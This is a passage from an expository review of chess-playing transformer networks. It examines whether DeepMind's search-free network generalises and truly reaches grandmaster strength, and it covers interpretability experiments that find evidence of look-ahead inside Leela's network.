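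### Whether the network memorised its answers

The test positions came from games played a month after the training games, but 14.7% of them were also in the training set, mostly from early in the game. Of the 10,000 puzzles, only 1.33%, or about 133, had starting positions in the training set. The network solved about 9,540 puzzles. Even if it had solved all 133 from memory, it would still have solved about 95% of the rest.

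This shows that the network isn't looking up stored positions, but it is weaker evidence that the network isn't relying on similar ones. A puzzle could differ from a training position by one irrelevant pawn, and a network that reused the answer would still count as generalising. A harder test uses positions that couldn't have closely resembled any in the training data.

Ruoss and colleagues ran one such test with their 9-million-weight network. It played Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start of the game, and was rated 1539 on Lichess against bots, compared with 2054 in ordinary chess. Lichess rates the two games separately, so the 515-point gap isn't an exact measure of the drop in strength, but the network clearly played the variant much worse.

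In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained their own network of 270 million weights on ChessBench's best-move labels. They first deleted positions with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three white queens, and positions in which a player has two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both kinds arise only when a pawn promotes, and together they made up less than half a percent of the data. The network chose each move in a single pass, and the program didn't filter out illegal moves, so the network had to follow the rules unaided. The last test in the table below uses artificial boards with two kings, two to four white rooks and three to fifteen white knights.

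| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Rooks and up to fifteen knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

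The network still followed the rules well in the altered puzzles, making only four illegal moves. Each moved a pinned piece, which would have exposed the network's own king to capture. It handled pins correctly in 338 other puzzles.

The quality of the network's judgement in these positions is harder to assess. It solved the altered puzzles almost as often as ordinary ones, so a third queen doesn't by itself make it play much worse. Its agreement with Stockfish fell by nearly half in altered positions from ordinary games, but a player with three queens usually has many good moves, whereas a puzzle has only one. Some of the moves that differed from Stockfish's may therefore have been just as good. The same is true of the Chess960 starting positions, where several first moves are about equally good. On the boards full of knights, the network made mostly legal moves but almost never the best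 one.

Whole games are a better test, and Mészáros and colleagues had their network play three kinds of chess against weakened engines. It scored 61% in ordinary chess and 36% in Chess960 against the five lowest skill levels of Stockfish. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king and Black wins by capturing everything, it scored 15% against a version of Stockfish built for chess variants. It won 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 as White, so it could make some progress toward a goal it had never trained for.

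On Lichess, however, the network had almost the same rating in Chess960 (1571) as in ordinary bullet chess (1550), the fastest common form of online chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because the shuffled starting position also hurts human opponents, who can no longer rely on memorised openings, while Stockfish searches either game in the same way. The ratings may also be misleading. In Chess960 the network scored 30% against opponents with an average rating of 2041. If all the opponents had been rated near that average, the Elo formula would put the network at about 1890 rather than 1571.

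This network is also much weaker than DeepMind's, which may partly explain its failures. It trained for the same number of steps but with batches one-sixteenth the size, and it learned from best moves, the weakest of the three targets. Still, DeepMind's small network also played Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess. In both cases, the evidence suggests that knowledge of the rules carries over to unfamiliar positions better than playing strength does. A network that worked out its moves entirely from the rules would lose less strength. But the tests can't show whether the network looks ahead in familiar positions, because look-ahead could depend on having learned which moves are worth considering there.

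### How much search "without search" allows

Ruoss and colleagues claim that their network plays without explicit search, which is accurate for the network itself. It scores each legal move from the current position, without being given the position the move would lead to. Stockfish did the searching earlier, when it produced the training values.

On Lichess, though, two extra rules helped the network. FEN doesn't record earlier positions, so the network can't tell when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. Under one of the rules, a separate program checked for such moves and set their value to 50%. The check covered only the next move, so an opponent could still steer the network into a repetition further ahead.

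The other rule deals with the top bin. In a game against a human rated 2145, the 9-million-weight network could have forced mate in three but chose a move that forced mate in five. Both moves were in the top bin, so the network's output did not favor the faster one. The network also has no memory of its earlier moves, so it may switch from one winning plan to another each turn and never finish. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when the network valued all five above 99% and Stockfish agreed.

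This help applied only when the network already had an overwhelming advantage, so it can't have won games that were still undecided. But an engine that uses search did finish some of the games used to calculate the Lichess ratings, and Ruoss and colleagues don't report how many.

Yoav Goldberg (2024) was impressed at first but concluded that the result "may not be as crazy and as interesting" as he had thought. He was responding partly to readers who took it as a sign of what neural networks in general can learn from observation. He mainly criticises modelling choices, such as leaving out the game's earlier moves, and argues that the repetition rule would be very hard to learn just by watching games. Arjun Panickssery, in *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, thinks these flaws are minor. He argues that the moves that led to a position hardly ever affect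 which move is best, and that a player could reach grandmaster level without knowing the repetition rule, especially if opponents don't exploit this.

Results from Mészáros and colleagues suggest that failing to detect repetition can lead to many draws. Their network had no fix for the problem, and it drew 41% of its bullet games on Lichess. They attribute the high rate to repetition, since the network can't detect that a position has occurred before. In their tournament against Stockfish, the network drew only 5% of its games. Stockfish can detect a coming repetition and so could avoid one when it was winning.

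### One network with two ratings

DeepMind's network was rated 2895 on Lichess when it played only humans and 2299 when it played mostly bots. A player rated 596 points above another on the same scale should score about 97 points in 100 games against them, but here both ratings belong to the same network. At least one of the ratings must therefore be a poor guide to how the network would do against other opponents.

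Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. Human players tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on and sometimes avoid losing because the network fails to finish the game. Humans and bots rarely play each other on Lichess, so the two groups' ratings can diverge. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots exploit more reliably than people do.

Ruoss and colleagues asked players of National Master strength and above to review the network's games, and the reviews supported the third reason. The network plays aggressively, often giving up material for a long-term attack, and it prefers moves that set the opponent difficult problems, even when better moves are available. This worked well against people. Most of its losses to bots came from a single tactical blunder. In one game, the network captured a pawn on h3 with its bishop and lost the bishop to a simple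 pawn advance.

In another game, the network, playing Black, gave up a rook for a knight and evaluated the position as better for Black. Stockfish's evaluation was very different, and the masters agreed with Stockfish. One move later, the network's evaluation was in line with Stockfish's. Any look-ahead the network may do was not enough to correct its evaluation a move earlier.

The absolute level of the ratings is also less certain than it appears in the table. Ruoss and colleagues set the scale of their tournament ratings by giving the 270-million-weight network its Lichess rating against bots, so the two figures of 2299 come from the same measurement. That rating is based on 228 games, and the rating against humans on 174. The Lichess ratings for Leela and Stockfish are based on only 30 to 46 games each. Leela's single-pass rating of 2224 comes from 37 games, so it is uncertain by roughly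 100 points either way.

### Is it grandmaster level?

To become a grandmaster, a player needs a rating of 2500 from FIDE, the international chess federation, and strong enough results in qualifying tournaments. FIDE's main list covers slow games played in person. Panickssery guesses that Lichess ratings are 200 to 300 points higher for the same skill, and perhaps more for the strongest players. For example, former world champion Magnus Carlsen's peak Lichess rating is 500 points above his peak FIDE rating. On that basis, a Lichess rating of 2895 might be barely grandmaster level, and 2299 might correspond to a FIDE rating of about 2000, the level of a good club player.

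Panickssery's other objection is that the people who played the network may not be typical players at their rating. Lichess doesn't pair bots with people who are simply looking for a game, so a person has to go to a list of bots and challenge one. He also found it odd that Ruoss and colleagues recruited masters to comment on the games but didn't have them play the network.

A regular Lichess player disputed the conversion in the comments. He wrote that most grandmasters have Lichess blitz ratings between 2600 and 2800, and that players with the titles just below grandmaster rarely exceed 2800. By that measure, a blitz rating of 2895 would be high even for a grandmaster, provided the network earned it against ordinary opposition.

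Ruoss's team replied too, saying that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz, that its human opponents ranged from beginners to grandmasters, and that it had lost only 2 of 365 games. They added that many of its opponents rated around 1500 were much stronger players using second accounts. If so, the network's rating would be too low, because beating those players raised it by less than it should have. Panickssery accepted the reply and wrote in a note added to his post that the network was as good as described.

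The 6–0 result is the best single piece of evidence for the claim. Two equal players who never drew would produce it one time in 64. But it comes from a comment that doesn't include the opponent's name or the games. Ruoss's team said that such matches were hard to publish for legal reasons, because strong players don't like to lose publicly, and because a meaningful result needs many games.

The record of 2 losses in 365 games shows that the network is far stronger than its average opponent, but not precisely how much stronger. If the other 363 games were all wins, the Elo formula would put the network about 900 points above its average opponent. Two more losses would lower that to about 780. Lichess uses a more elaborate system that updates after every game, but any rating system has trouble measuring a player who almost never loses. More games against grandmasters would improve the estimate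 far more than games against other players.

The published paper's title drops the word "grandmaster", but its abstract still claims grandmaster-level play, though only against humans. Ruoss and colleagues also note that someone who played the network repeatedly might find weaknesses, since it nearly always plays the same move in the same position.

### The comparison with Leela

Panickssery noticed that the first version of the paper didn't mention Leela, which was already using transformers. One reader of his post assumed that DeepMind's network was the strongest yet to play without search, and another replied that Leela's newest networks might well be stronger.

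The Lc0 team tested this in February 2024 on 1,000 Lichess puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800. They followed DeepMind's method, which counts a puzzle as solved only if the network finds every move, and used one-step lookup to choose moves with Leela's value networks. Their newest networks did significantly better than DeepMind's largest. One of them, BT4, did better even when it played in a single pass and DeepMind's network had the advantage of one-step lookup.

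Puzzle results can mislead about playing strength, and the margin was smaller in games. In DeepMind's own tournament, Leela's older T82 network was about level with the 270-million-weight network in single-pass play and 119 points ahead with one-step lookup. T82 also took about 4 milliseconds per move in single-pass play, compared with 57 for DeepMind's network. Unlike that network's input, Leela's includes earlier positions from the game, which lets it recognise repetitions.

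Ruoss and colleagues added these results to the later version of the paper and acknowledged that Leela's networks reach higher ratings without search. They point out that Leela is a long-running project built to play strong chess, with many adaptations to the game, while they wanted to find out how much of Stockfish a fairly standard transformer could learn. The distinction is reasonable, but others had probably already matched their network's strength, so the paper's lasting contribution is ChessBench and the experiments on it.

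### What nobody has tested

Later papers have repeated the label. Mészáros et al. and Monroe et al. both write that networks of this kind have reached grandmaster level. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) applies the term to BT4 choosing each move in a single forward pass, and reports that the network won all five games against a human rated above 2100. If there were no draws, a player rated 200 points above the opponent would win five games in a row about a quarter of the time, so the result is consistent with a strength of 2300 as well as one of 2600.

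Miłosz and colleagues, who worked with the same BT4 network, write "master" instead of "grandmaster" because they think "grandmaster" goes beyond the evidence. They count that five-game match as the only reported result against a human outside Lichess blitz, apparently leaving aside the 6–0 score that Ruoss's team had mentioned in a comment. They also point out that nobody has tested any of these networks at classical time controls, in which a game can last several hours.

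A human grandmaster plays much better with two hours than with three minutes, because there is more time to calculate. A network that evaluates each position once, or each legal move once, chooses the same move however long it has. It should therefore be strongest relative to humans in fast games, and the human ratings and results in DeepMind's favour all come from blitz. The network could regularly beat grandmasters at three minutes a game and still lose to them at classical speed, where they would have time to find the tactical mistakes that bots already punish.

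## Experiments that found future moves inside Leela

Match results and puzzle scores can't show whether a network found its move by recognising patterns or by looking ahead, so Jenner and colleagues changed or deleted small parts of a network's computation and measured how this affected the probability of the winning move. They used T82-768x15x24h, the Leela transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million weights, and ran it without external search.

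Leela's policy head scores a move using only its source and target squares, so the researchers guessed that earlier layers might also store future moves on the squares those moves involve. In their example puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6, information about the rook's upcoming checkmate should then be stored at h4.

### Choosing puzzles that patterns don't easily solve

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a principal variation of at least three moves. Many of these puzzles are easy. In the post announcing their findings, Erik Jenner recalls that early experiments on tactical puzzles gave noisy results and often small effects. He thinks this was because simple pattern matching could solve many of the puzzles.

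The team therefore filtered the puzzles with Little Demon 2, a much weaker convolutional Leela network with only 390,000 weights. They kept a puzzle only if Little Demon 2 gave a probability of 10% or less to every move the solver had to find, while the large network gave each of those moves at least 50%. Little Demon 2 also had to give at least 50% to the opponent's reply. This last condition selects puzzles with one obvious reply, and therefore one particular third move to look for inside the large network.

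About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set, passed. The team chose the thresholds after looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them based on later results.

The 10% limit applies to the third move as well as the first, so the weak network fails to find the third move even from the position just before it. This makes it less likely that the later results come from an obvious attacking move that any chess network would find.

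The team also had to change the large network slightly. Leela normally receives the last eight positions of a game, and its output sometimes changed a lot, for no clear reason, when the earlier positions changed. Inventing a plausible history for every altered board would have been difficult, so they fine-tuned the network to work from the current position alone. The new version played as well as the original, and in an informal check, the attention heads they had already studied still seemed to have the same functions.

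### Swapping activations between two boards

Activation patching uses two boards that differ in one detail. The network first evaluates the altered board, and the program saves its activations. The network then evaluates the original board, but at one square and layer the program replaces the 768 numbers with those saved from the altered board. The remaining layers run as usual. If the winning move's probability falls, the overwritten numbers contained information about the original board that the network used.

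The result depends heavily on how the two boards differ. If they differ a lot, almost every activation changes and almost every square looks important. Jenner and colleagues wanted a small change that ruins the winning move for a subtle reason. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred candidates by adding or removing a pawn, or by moving another piece to an empty square. It kept only legal positions in which Leela's probability for the original winning move fell below 10%.

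The program then used Little Demon 2, the weak network, as a filter again. It rejected any change that lowered the weak network's log odds for the winning move by more than 0.2, since such changes often spoil the move in an obvious way, for example by placing an enemy pawn where it attacks the move's target square. It also rejected changes that made the position much better for the player to move, because these can make the old winning move second-best just by adding a better one, such as capturing a free queen. From the remaining candidates, it picked the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least.

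Jenner and colleagues measured each effect as a drop in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the winning move. A probability of 50% has log odds of $\ln 1 = 0$. If an intervention lowers the log odds by 1.88, the new probability is

$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{1.88}} = \frac{1}{7.55} \approx 0.13$$

A drop of 1.88 always divides the odds by about 6.6, but what that does to the probability depends on where it started.

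| Probability before | After a drop of 0.55 | After a drop of 1.5 | After a drop of 1.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 18% | 13% |
| 70% | 57% | 34% | 26% |
| 90% | 84% | 67% | 58% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 94% |

An average drop doesn't show how often the network changed its move, because a network that gave the winning move a 99% probability would still play it after a drop of 1.88. For comparison, overwriting all 64 squares at once would reproduce the network's answer on the altered board. In every puzzle, the winning move's probability would then fall from at least 50% to below 10%, a drop of at least 2.2.

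### The square where the third move lands

The square where patching has the largest effect changes across the network's layers. In the example puzzle, the altered board differs from the original at h6. Patching matters most at h6 in the early layers, h4 becomes important in the middle layers, and g6 matters most in the late ones.

Two of these squares, h6 and g6, were bound to matter. The boards differ only at h6, so every later difference must start there, and the policy head computes the knight move's score partly from g6. But nothing in the architecture makes h4 special. A piece on h6 matters to this combination mainly because it would block the rook's check from h4 to the black king on h8. Information about the change travels from h6 to h4 and then to g6, which is the route it would take if the network calculated that the mate fails and therefore rejected the sacrifice.

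The same sequence appears in the averages over all the puzzles. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the winning move's log odds by 1.88 on average. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the other 61 squares, excluding the changed square and the target squares of the first and third moves. These maxima averaged 0.55. The comparison is demanding because it sets the largest of 61 effects against the effect of one square chosen in advance on the basis of the hypothesis.

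In the example puzzle, disrupting h4 makes the knight move less likely, which suggests that what happens on h4 counts in favor of that move in the network's computation. The rook can already move to h4 in the starting position, so h4 might instead matter only because the network evaluates the rook move as an alternative. In that case, disrupting h4 should mostly weaken the alternative and make the knight move more likely.

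Patching doesn't reveal what the information at h4 is, so a pattern that only registers whether Black guards the square could also explain this result.

### An attention weight that connects the two moves

To find out how the information gets from h4 to g6, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one attention head at a time. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any of the other 359 heads.

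In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of L12H12's 4,096 attention weights carried information from the third move's target square to the first move's. In the example puzzle, that is the link from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information "backward in time", since it goes from a later move to an earlier one.

They then set only this weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the winning move's log odds fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The researchers could say in advance which of about 1.5 million attention weights would have this effect. The head's layer also fits, since the third move's target square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's target square matters more after layer 12.

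In most puzzles, though, cutting this link had an effect of less than 1.5. Other heads may carry similar information, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that L12H12 is the only route.

They repeated these tests with the value head, measuring the log odds of winning instead of the log odds of the winning move. The results were similar, which makes sense because the value and policy heads share nearly all of the network. L12H12 mattered about as much, and another attention head, L14H3, was important only for the value head. The information at the third move's target square therefore affects the network's evaluation of the position as well as its choice of move.

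### What the piece would do when it gets there

A rook on h4 matters because of what it attacks from there. Jenner and colleagues cut a different set of links to test whether the network uses information about such attacks.

Some of Leela's attention heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. By inspecting attention patterns in random positions, the team found 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers. They left out the other pieces. Few of the puzzles begin with a king move, pawns move and capture in different ways, and the network has at most a handful of queen heads, perhaps because it combines rook and bishop heads instead.

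For each puzzle, the researchers took the heads that match the piece making the third move and zeroed the weights that carry information out of that move's target square. If the third move is rook to h4, this cuts the links from h4 to the squares a rook could attack from there, but only in the rook heads. They kept the link back to the rook's current square, d4, so that the network could still represent the rook move itself. They used only puzzles that continue beyond the third move, so that there were further consequences to work out. This excludes the example puzzle, which ends in mate on the third move.

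In 60% of these puzzles, the winning move's log odds fell by at least 1.5. Cutting the links in heads for other piece types did little damage, and so did cutting them from a random square.

This result is harder to explain by the general importance of one square. If h4 mattered only because Black might guard it, the damage would have no obvious reason to depend on whether the heads match the piece that will land there. The network seems to use something closer to "what a rook on h4 would attack" than to "whether h4 is safe". The heads surely also do simpler things, such as track what the pieces attack now, and the experiment can't completely separate the two functions. But the comparisons with other heads and squares make it unlikely that the damage comes only from losing ordinary information.

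### Reading the third move with a probe

Interventions show that a square matters but not what the network has stored there. Probes address that question more directly. Jenner and colleagues trained one after each layer to find the third move's target square, and they modelled its design on L12H12, which scores pairs of squares in a similar way:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\!\left((h_y^L)^\top U^\top V\,h_{t_1}^L + c\right)$$

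Here $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the target squares of the first and third moves, and $h_y^L$ is the list of 768 numbers that the network holds at square $y$ after layer $L$. The matrices $U$ and $V$ each reduce such a list to 32 numbers. The probe multiplies the two short lists entry by entry, adds the products to get a score for square $y$, and turns the scores for all 64 squares into probabilities. The constant $c$ is the same for every square, so it cancels out. The probe is called bilinear because each score is linear in the numbers at one square when the numbers at the other are held fixed.

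The probe therefore takes as input the square where the first move lands, taken from Leela's own output, and predicts the square where the future move lands. A second probe of the same form, with its own matrices, then predicts which square the piece making that future move comes from, given where it lands.

Jenner and colleagues trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The paper's abstract gives this as the accuracy for predicting the move, but it is the accuracy for predicting the target square alone.

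The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights. Guessing among 64 squares would give under 2%, so even a random network preserves enough information about the pieces for a probe to learn a few regularities. Most of the 92% must come from what Leela learned in training. Still, a random network is an easy baseline because its layers do no useful chess computation. Probing a trained network that can't solve these puzzles, such as Little Demon 2, would better show how much of the 92% depends on the ability to solve them.

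The same two matrices work for all 64 squares, all piece types and every kind of tactic in the test set. If the network used a separate code for each familiar combination, those codes would be hard to read with only two matrices, so it probably marks the square of the later move in a fairly uniform format.

A probe may find information that the network does not use. In *38.3*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, Jenner said that the probing result alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret (Filan, 2024). Subtracting the direction the probe had found often made the network play worse, but so did other changes of similar size. It would be more convincing if writing a different third move into the activations made the network choose a different first move to match. Jenner said the team had no such results.

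The probe also finds a move, not a future position. The team first considered looking for representations of future boards, but there were too many ways to define the target. For example, the network might represent the most likely future board, or a separate board for each candidate move. None of their experiments shows that Leela represents the position after the sacrifice and the capture.

### How much the choice of puzzles matters

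The puzzle filters used only the two networks' outputs, not their activations, so they can't have produced the difference between 1.88 and 0.55 by themselves. But they affect how common look-ahead appears to be. In the comments under Jenner and colleagues' announcement, Jenner wrote that the mechanisms seemed "much less prevalent in random states", though this was an informal impression. The experiments don't estimate how often look-ahead determines Leela's move in an ordinary game.

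The choice of altered boards also makes an effect at the third move's target square more likely than it would be with random changes. The program looked for changes that ruin the winning move in a way that a weak network misses, and many of these will work by spoiling a later move. Still, the network registers the problem on the square where the later move lands, when it could have registered it only at the first move's target square or weakly across the whole board.

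Even within the filtered set, some puzzles showed almost no effect. Jenner told Filan that the team had looked at several of them and could find a reason each time, but he conceded that "maybe that shouldn't convince readers". He guesses that some look-ahead always takes place, but that the output doesn't depend on it when simpler heuristics already find the move. That would explain these results, but so would a lack of look-ahead in those positions, and these experiments can't distinguish the two.

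The team included only puzzles that Leela solves. In the first version of the paper, Jenner and colleagues argued that there was no reason to expect the network to represent the correct line in puzzles it fails. In the published version, they gave a more practical reason. A failed puzzle has one correct line but many wrong ones, and they wouldn't know which wrong line to look for. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) later repeated the three kinds of test in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, both on puzzles the network fails and on 23,601 puzzles it solves, where the probe's accuracy was 90%. They report look-ahead in some of the failed puzzles too.

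The filters also skewed the set of positions. In 83% of the puzzles, compared with 47% of the original Lichess set, the opponent's reply lands on the first move's target square, usually because the solver sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. Jenner and colleagues reported results separately for the remaining 17%, and nearly all the effects were weaker there. For L12H12 the pattern was reversed. Zeroing its other 4,095 weights did more damage than zeroing the link between the two target squares, so the head may function differently in these positions.

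Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the same puzzles more finely, by which moves share a target square. Among three-move puzzles, L12H12 had its largest effect, a drop of 0.73, when the opponent recaptures on the first move's target square and the third move lands elsewhere. When all three moves land on the same square, two heads in layer 11 mattered more. When the reply lands on a different square from the first move, no single head had much effect.

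This is some evidence against the idea that Leela has one general procedure for looking ahead, since such a procedure should work in much the same way whether or not the opponent recaptures on the same square. In the other positions, the network may spread the computation over many heads, so that patching them one at a time misses it. Or it may have separate machinery for sacrifices, which are common in hard puzzles and have a simple structure. The main results apply mostly to sacrifices, and the evidence for look-ahead in other tactics is weaker.

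### The opponent's reply

Any calculation of the knight sacrifice has to include Black's capture, which takes a pawn off the h-file and lets the rook give mate. The example puzzle can't show whether the second move's target square matters, because the knight and the pawn that captures it both land on g6. In puzzles where the two squares differ, Jenner and colleagues found that the second move's target square had little effect. Cruz likewise found no group of puzzles in which a separate second-move square played a significant direct role.

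Jenner and colleagues offer two possible explanations. First, the filters kept only puzzles with an obvious reply, so the network may need little computation to find it. Second, hiding the opponent's best reply from the network should not make the first move look worse. If Black's only good defence is hidden, for example, White's move looks at least as good as before, so a test that measures drops in that move's log odds would miss the change.

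The second explanation fits some cases but not all. Sometimes the combination works only because the reply opens a line or draws a defender away. If the network loses the information about that reply, it should then rate the first move lower. A network that steps through the moves in order should show this effect at least occasionally.

Cruz found that probes can read information about the second move from the network, but this doesn't prove that the network uses it. In the announcement of the paper, Jenner also mentions an attention head that seems to focus on the opponent's likely moves, but the team didn't study it systematically. The evidence is therefore stronger for a link between the solver's own two moves than for a complete simulation of move, reply and follow-up.

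### Could patterns explain the results?

A reader of Jenner's post argued in the comments that these methods cannot distinguish look-ahead from what the reader called multi-move pattern recognition. On this view, the network first learns that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, another white piece covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to reach the h-file. With further training, it learns that the sacrifice fails if, for example, a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 or a black knight on g2 guards h4. A network that relied on such a pattern would also need information from h4, so disturbing h4 would spoil its answer.

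This is a serious objection to the patching result, but it accounts less well for the rest of the evidence. The pattern's conditions, such as a covered g8 and a clear path for the rook, involve many squares. The objection would have to explain why the square where the later move lands matters more than any of the other 61. It would also have to explain why the same link in the same head matters across puzzles with different pieces on different squares, why the damage depends on the type of piece that will arrive, and why one small probe can find the later move's square in nearly all the puzzles.

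A collection of unrelated patterns, each tied to particular squares, can't easily do this. It could if the patterns shared parts, with some heads computing what a piece would attack from a new square and others carrying the result back to the first move. But that system would already be looking ahead, since a specific later move helps to decide the present one. The reader accepted that Leela has general circuits for tracking which squares a piece can reach. The remaining disagreement was over whether the network can combine them in ways that didn't occur in training.

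Jenner replied that this is a matter of degree. If the training games include a rook mate on h4 that fails because a bishop can block on h6, the network might learn only that case, or it might also handle mates from h3, rook mates along any file, mates by other pieces, or a rook that traps a queen instead of a king. Jenner would place Leela somewhere in the middle of this range. His main evidence that it uses the same mechanisms across many kinds of position was the attention heads, and he considered the probe more open to dispute. The reader didn't accept the scale, because even very broad patterns are still patterns. To the reader, looking ahead means following a line to its end and seeing what is there, which can work even for a combination unlike any in the training data.

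The experiments don't settle how the network looks ahead, because they locate information without showing the steps that produce it. Jenner told Filan that the network might start from an attractive later move, such as a mate, and look for a way to prepare it, or it might start from several possible first moves and consider how each could continue, which would require comparing lines. Both procedures would put information about the third move on that move's target square and send it to the first move's target square. Cruz, who used the same methods, also concluded that they can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

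The reader proposed a training experiment that would test the disagreement more directly. A network would learn to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate. The researchers would remove every example of one tactical theme from the mate-prediction data but leave it in the move data, so the network would learn to play the theme's moves but not that they lead to mate. It should still predict the mate if it can follow its own moves to the end of the line, but fail if it relies on recognising the theme. Jenner expected the network to succeed with a very narrow theme. He was much less sure about a broad one, such as all back-rank mates, and thought success would depend on how much of the computation the two tasks shared.

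## How far ahead the network looks, and whether it compares lines

The experiments on Leela connect the solver's first move to their second, which is the third move of the line. Many combinations are longer, and a player who calculates also has to choose between lines. Cruz applied patching, zeroing and probes to the same 109-million-weight network, using longer puzzles and puzzles with two competing lines. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Rui Lin and colleagues used a different method on the stronger BT4 network.

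### A code for types of puzzle

Cruz describes each puzzle with a string of digits, one for each move's target square. The first target square is 1, and a later move gets a new digit only if no earlier move in the line landed on the same square. In the knight sacrifice, the knight lands on g6, the pawn captures it there and the rook lands on h4, so the code is 112. A puzzle is 123 if all three moves land on different squares. In a 122 puzzle, the solver's second move captures the piece the opponent just moved.

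The code ignores the pieces' starting squares. To check whether this affected the results, Cruz split the 112 puzzles by their starting squares and found no significant difference between the groups.

Cruz used three sets of puzzles. The first was the set of about 22,000 that Jenner and colleagues had selected, used for lines of three and five moves. The second was a new set of about 2,200 puzzles with lines of exactly seven moves. The third had 609 puzzles, each with two competing lines.

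Hard seven-move puzzles are scarce, so Cruz loosened the filters for that set. The weak network could give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and it no longer had to give the opponent's reply a high probability. The large network still had to give at least 50% to each of the first three moves, but Cruz lists no such condition for the fifth or seventh. In some of these puzzles, the large network may therefore not choose the correct seventh move even when it reaches that position, which would weaken any internal trace of the move at the starting position.

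### The fifth and seventh moves

Probes predict moves less accurately the later the move is. In 1123456 puzzles, where only the first two moves share a target square, probes predict the seventh move's target square only slightly better than the same kind of probe does on a network with random weights. Cruz plots these accuracies as curves but doesn't state the values.

In 12345 puzzles, the probes also found the opponent's moves with high accuracy, which generally peaked at layer 13. The fourth move in the line, played by the opponent, was harder to find than the fifth, played by the solver, even though the fifth depends on the fourth. This could happen even if the network works through the line in order, because a losing opponent often has several equally hopeless replies and the solver may have the same answer to all of them.

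Patching gives similar results for how far ahead the network looks, and it also shows how much the effect depends on the type of puzzle. The table compares lines by their last three moves and gives the effect of patching the last move's target square.

| Last three moves | Three-move lines | Five-move lines | Seven-move lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the solver moves elsewhere | 112: strongest | 11223: strong | 1123334: small |
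| All three land on different squares | 123: weaker | 11234: moderate | 1123345: small |
| The solver captures the piece that just replied | 122: weakest | 11233: barely any | 1123344: smallest |

The order is the same for third and fifth moves, and it partly holds for seventh moves. Cruz takes this as a sign that the network handles later moves with the same mechanism as the third. The pattern is evidence for that, but Cruz found it in the same puzzles, so it still needs a test on new ones. Recaptures may have a weak effect because they are usually obvious moves, and the network may not need to store much about them.

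Cruz writes in the abstract that the network can process "information about board states up to seven moves ahead". This somewhat overstates the result, because the experiments concern target squares, not whole boards, and the count includes the move about to be played, so the seventh move is only six moves after it. Cruz also calls the seventh move's effect small and suggests that this depth is near the network's limit. The fifth move is the deepest one with a clear effect, which appears only in some types of puzzle.

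### Which heads carry the information

The attention head L12H12 sends information from the third move's target square to the first's, and it also sends information back from the target squares of later moves. In 11223 puzzles, it carries information from the fifth move's square directly to the first's, and also to the third's. In three groups of seven-move puzzles, it plays a small part in carrying information from the seventh move's square to the first's.

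A tree search evaluates the end of a line and passes the result back one move at a time, because each player's choice depends on what follows it. A direct link from the fifth move's square to the first move's square skips that process. The link could carry the information that a useful move will be available on a certain square, without showing whether the opponent can prevent it in between.

Another head, L12H17, sends information from the third move's square to the first's in some five-move puzzles, but it hardly matters in three-move puzzles. It is more active in lines that don't end in mate, while L12H12 is more active in lines that do. The network therefore seems to reuse components when looking different distances ahead, but to have partly separate components for different kinds of tactic.

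No single head has a strong effect in five-move groups such as 12233 and 12234, as in the three-move groups 122 and 123, so the mechanism there is unknown. The rule for L12H12 has exceptions. In 12334 puzzles, for instance, Cruz expected the head to carry information mainly from the fifth move's square, but it mostly carried information from the third move's square.

### Puzzles with two competing lines

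To see whether the network follows more than one line, Cruz looked for positions in which it gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each. Within each line, the network had to give at least 70% to the opponent's reply and to the solver's next move. Neither line could end in mate, and the first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. Of Lichess's 4,062,423 puzzles, 609 met these conditions.

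The altered boards spoiled both lines. Each line's first move was still legal, but the network rated it much lower. Cruz then damaged one line at a time by patching a square that belonged to only that line.

Patching the alternative's first-move square consistently raised the log odds of the main first move, as expected, because the policy head computes the alternative's score partly from that square. Patching the alternative's third-move square often had the same effect. When Cruz instead patched the main line's third-move square, the alternative often gained. The network therefore appears to store, for each candidate first move, a later move that supports it.

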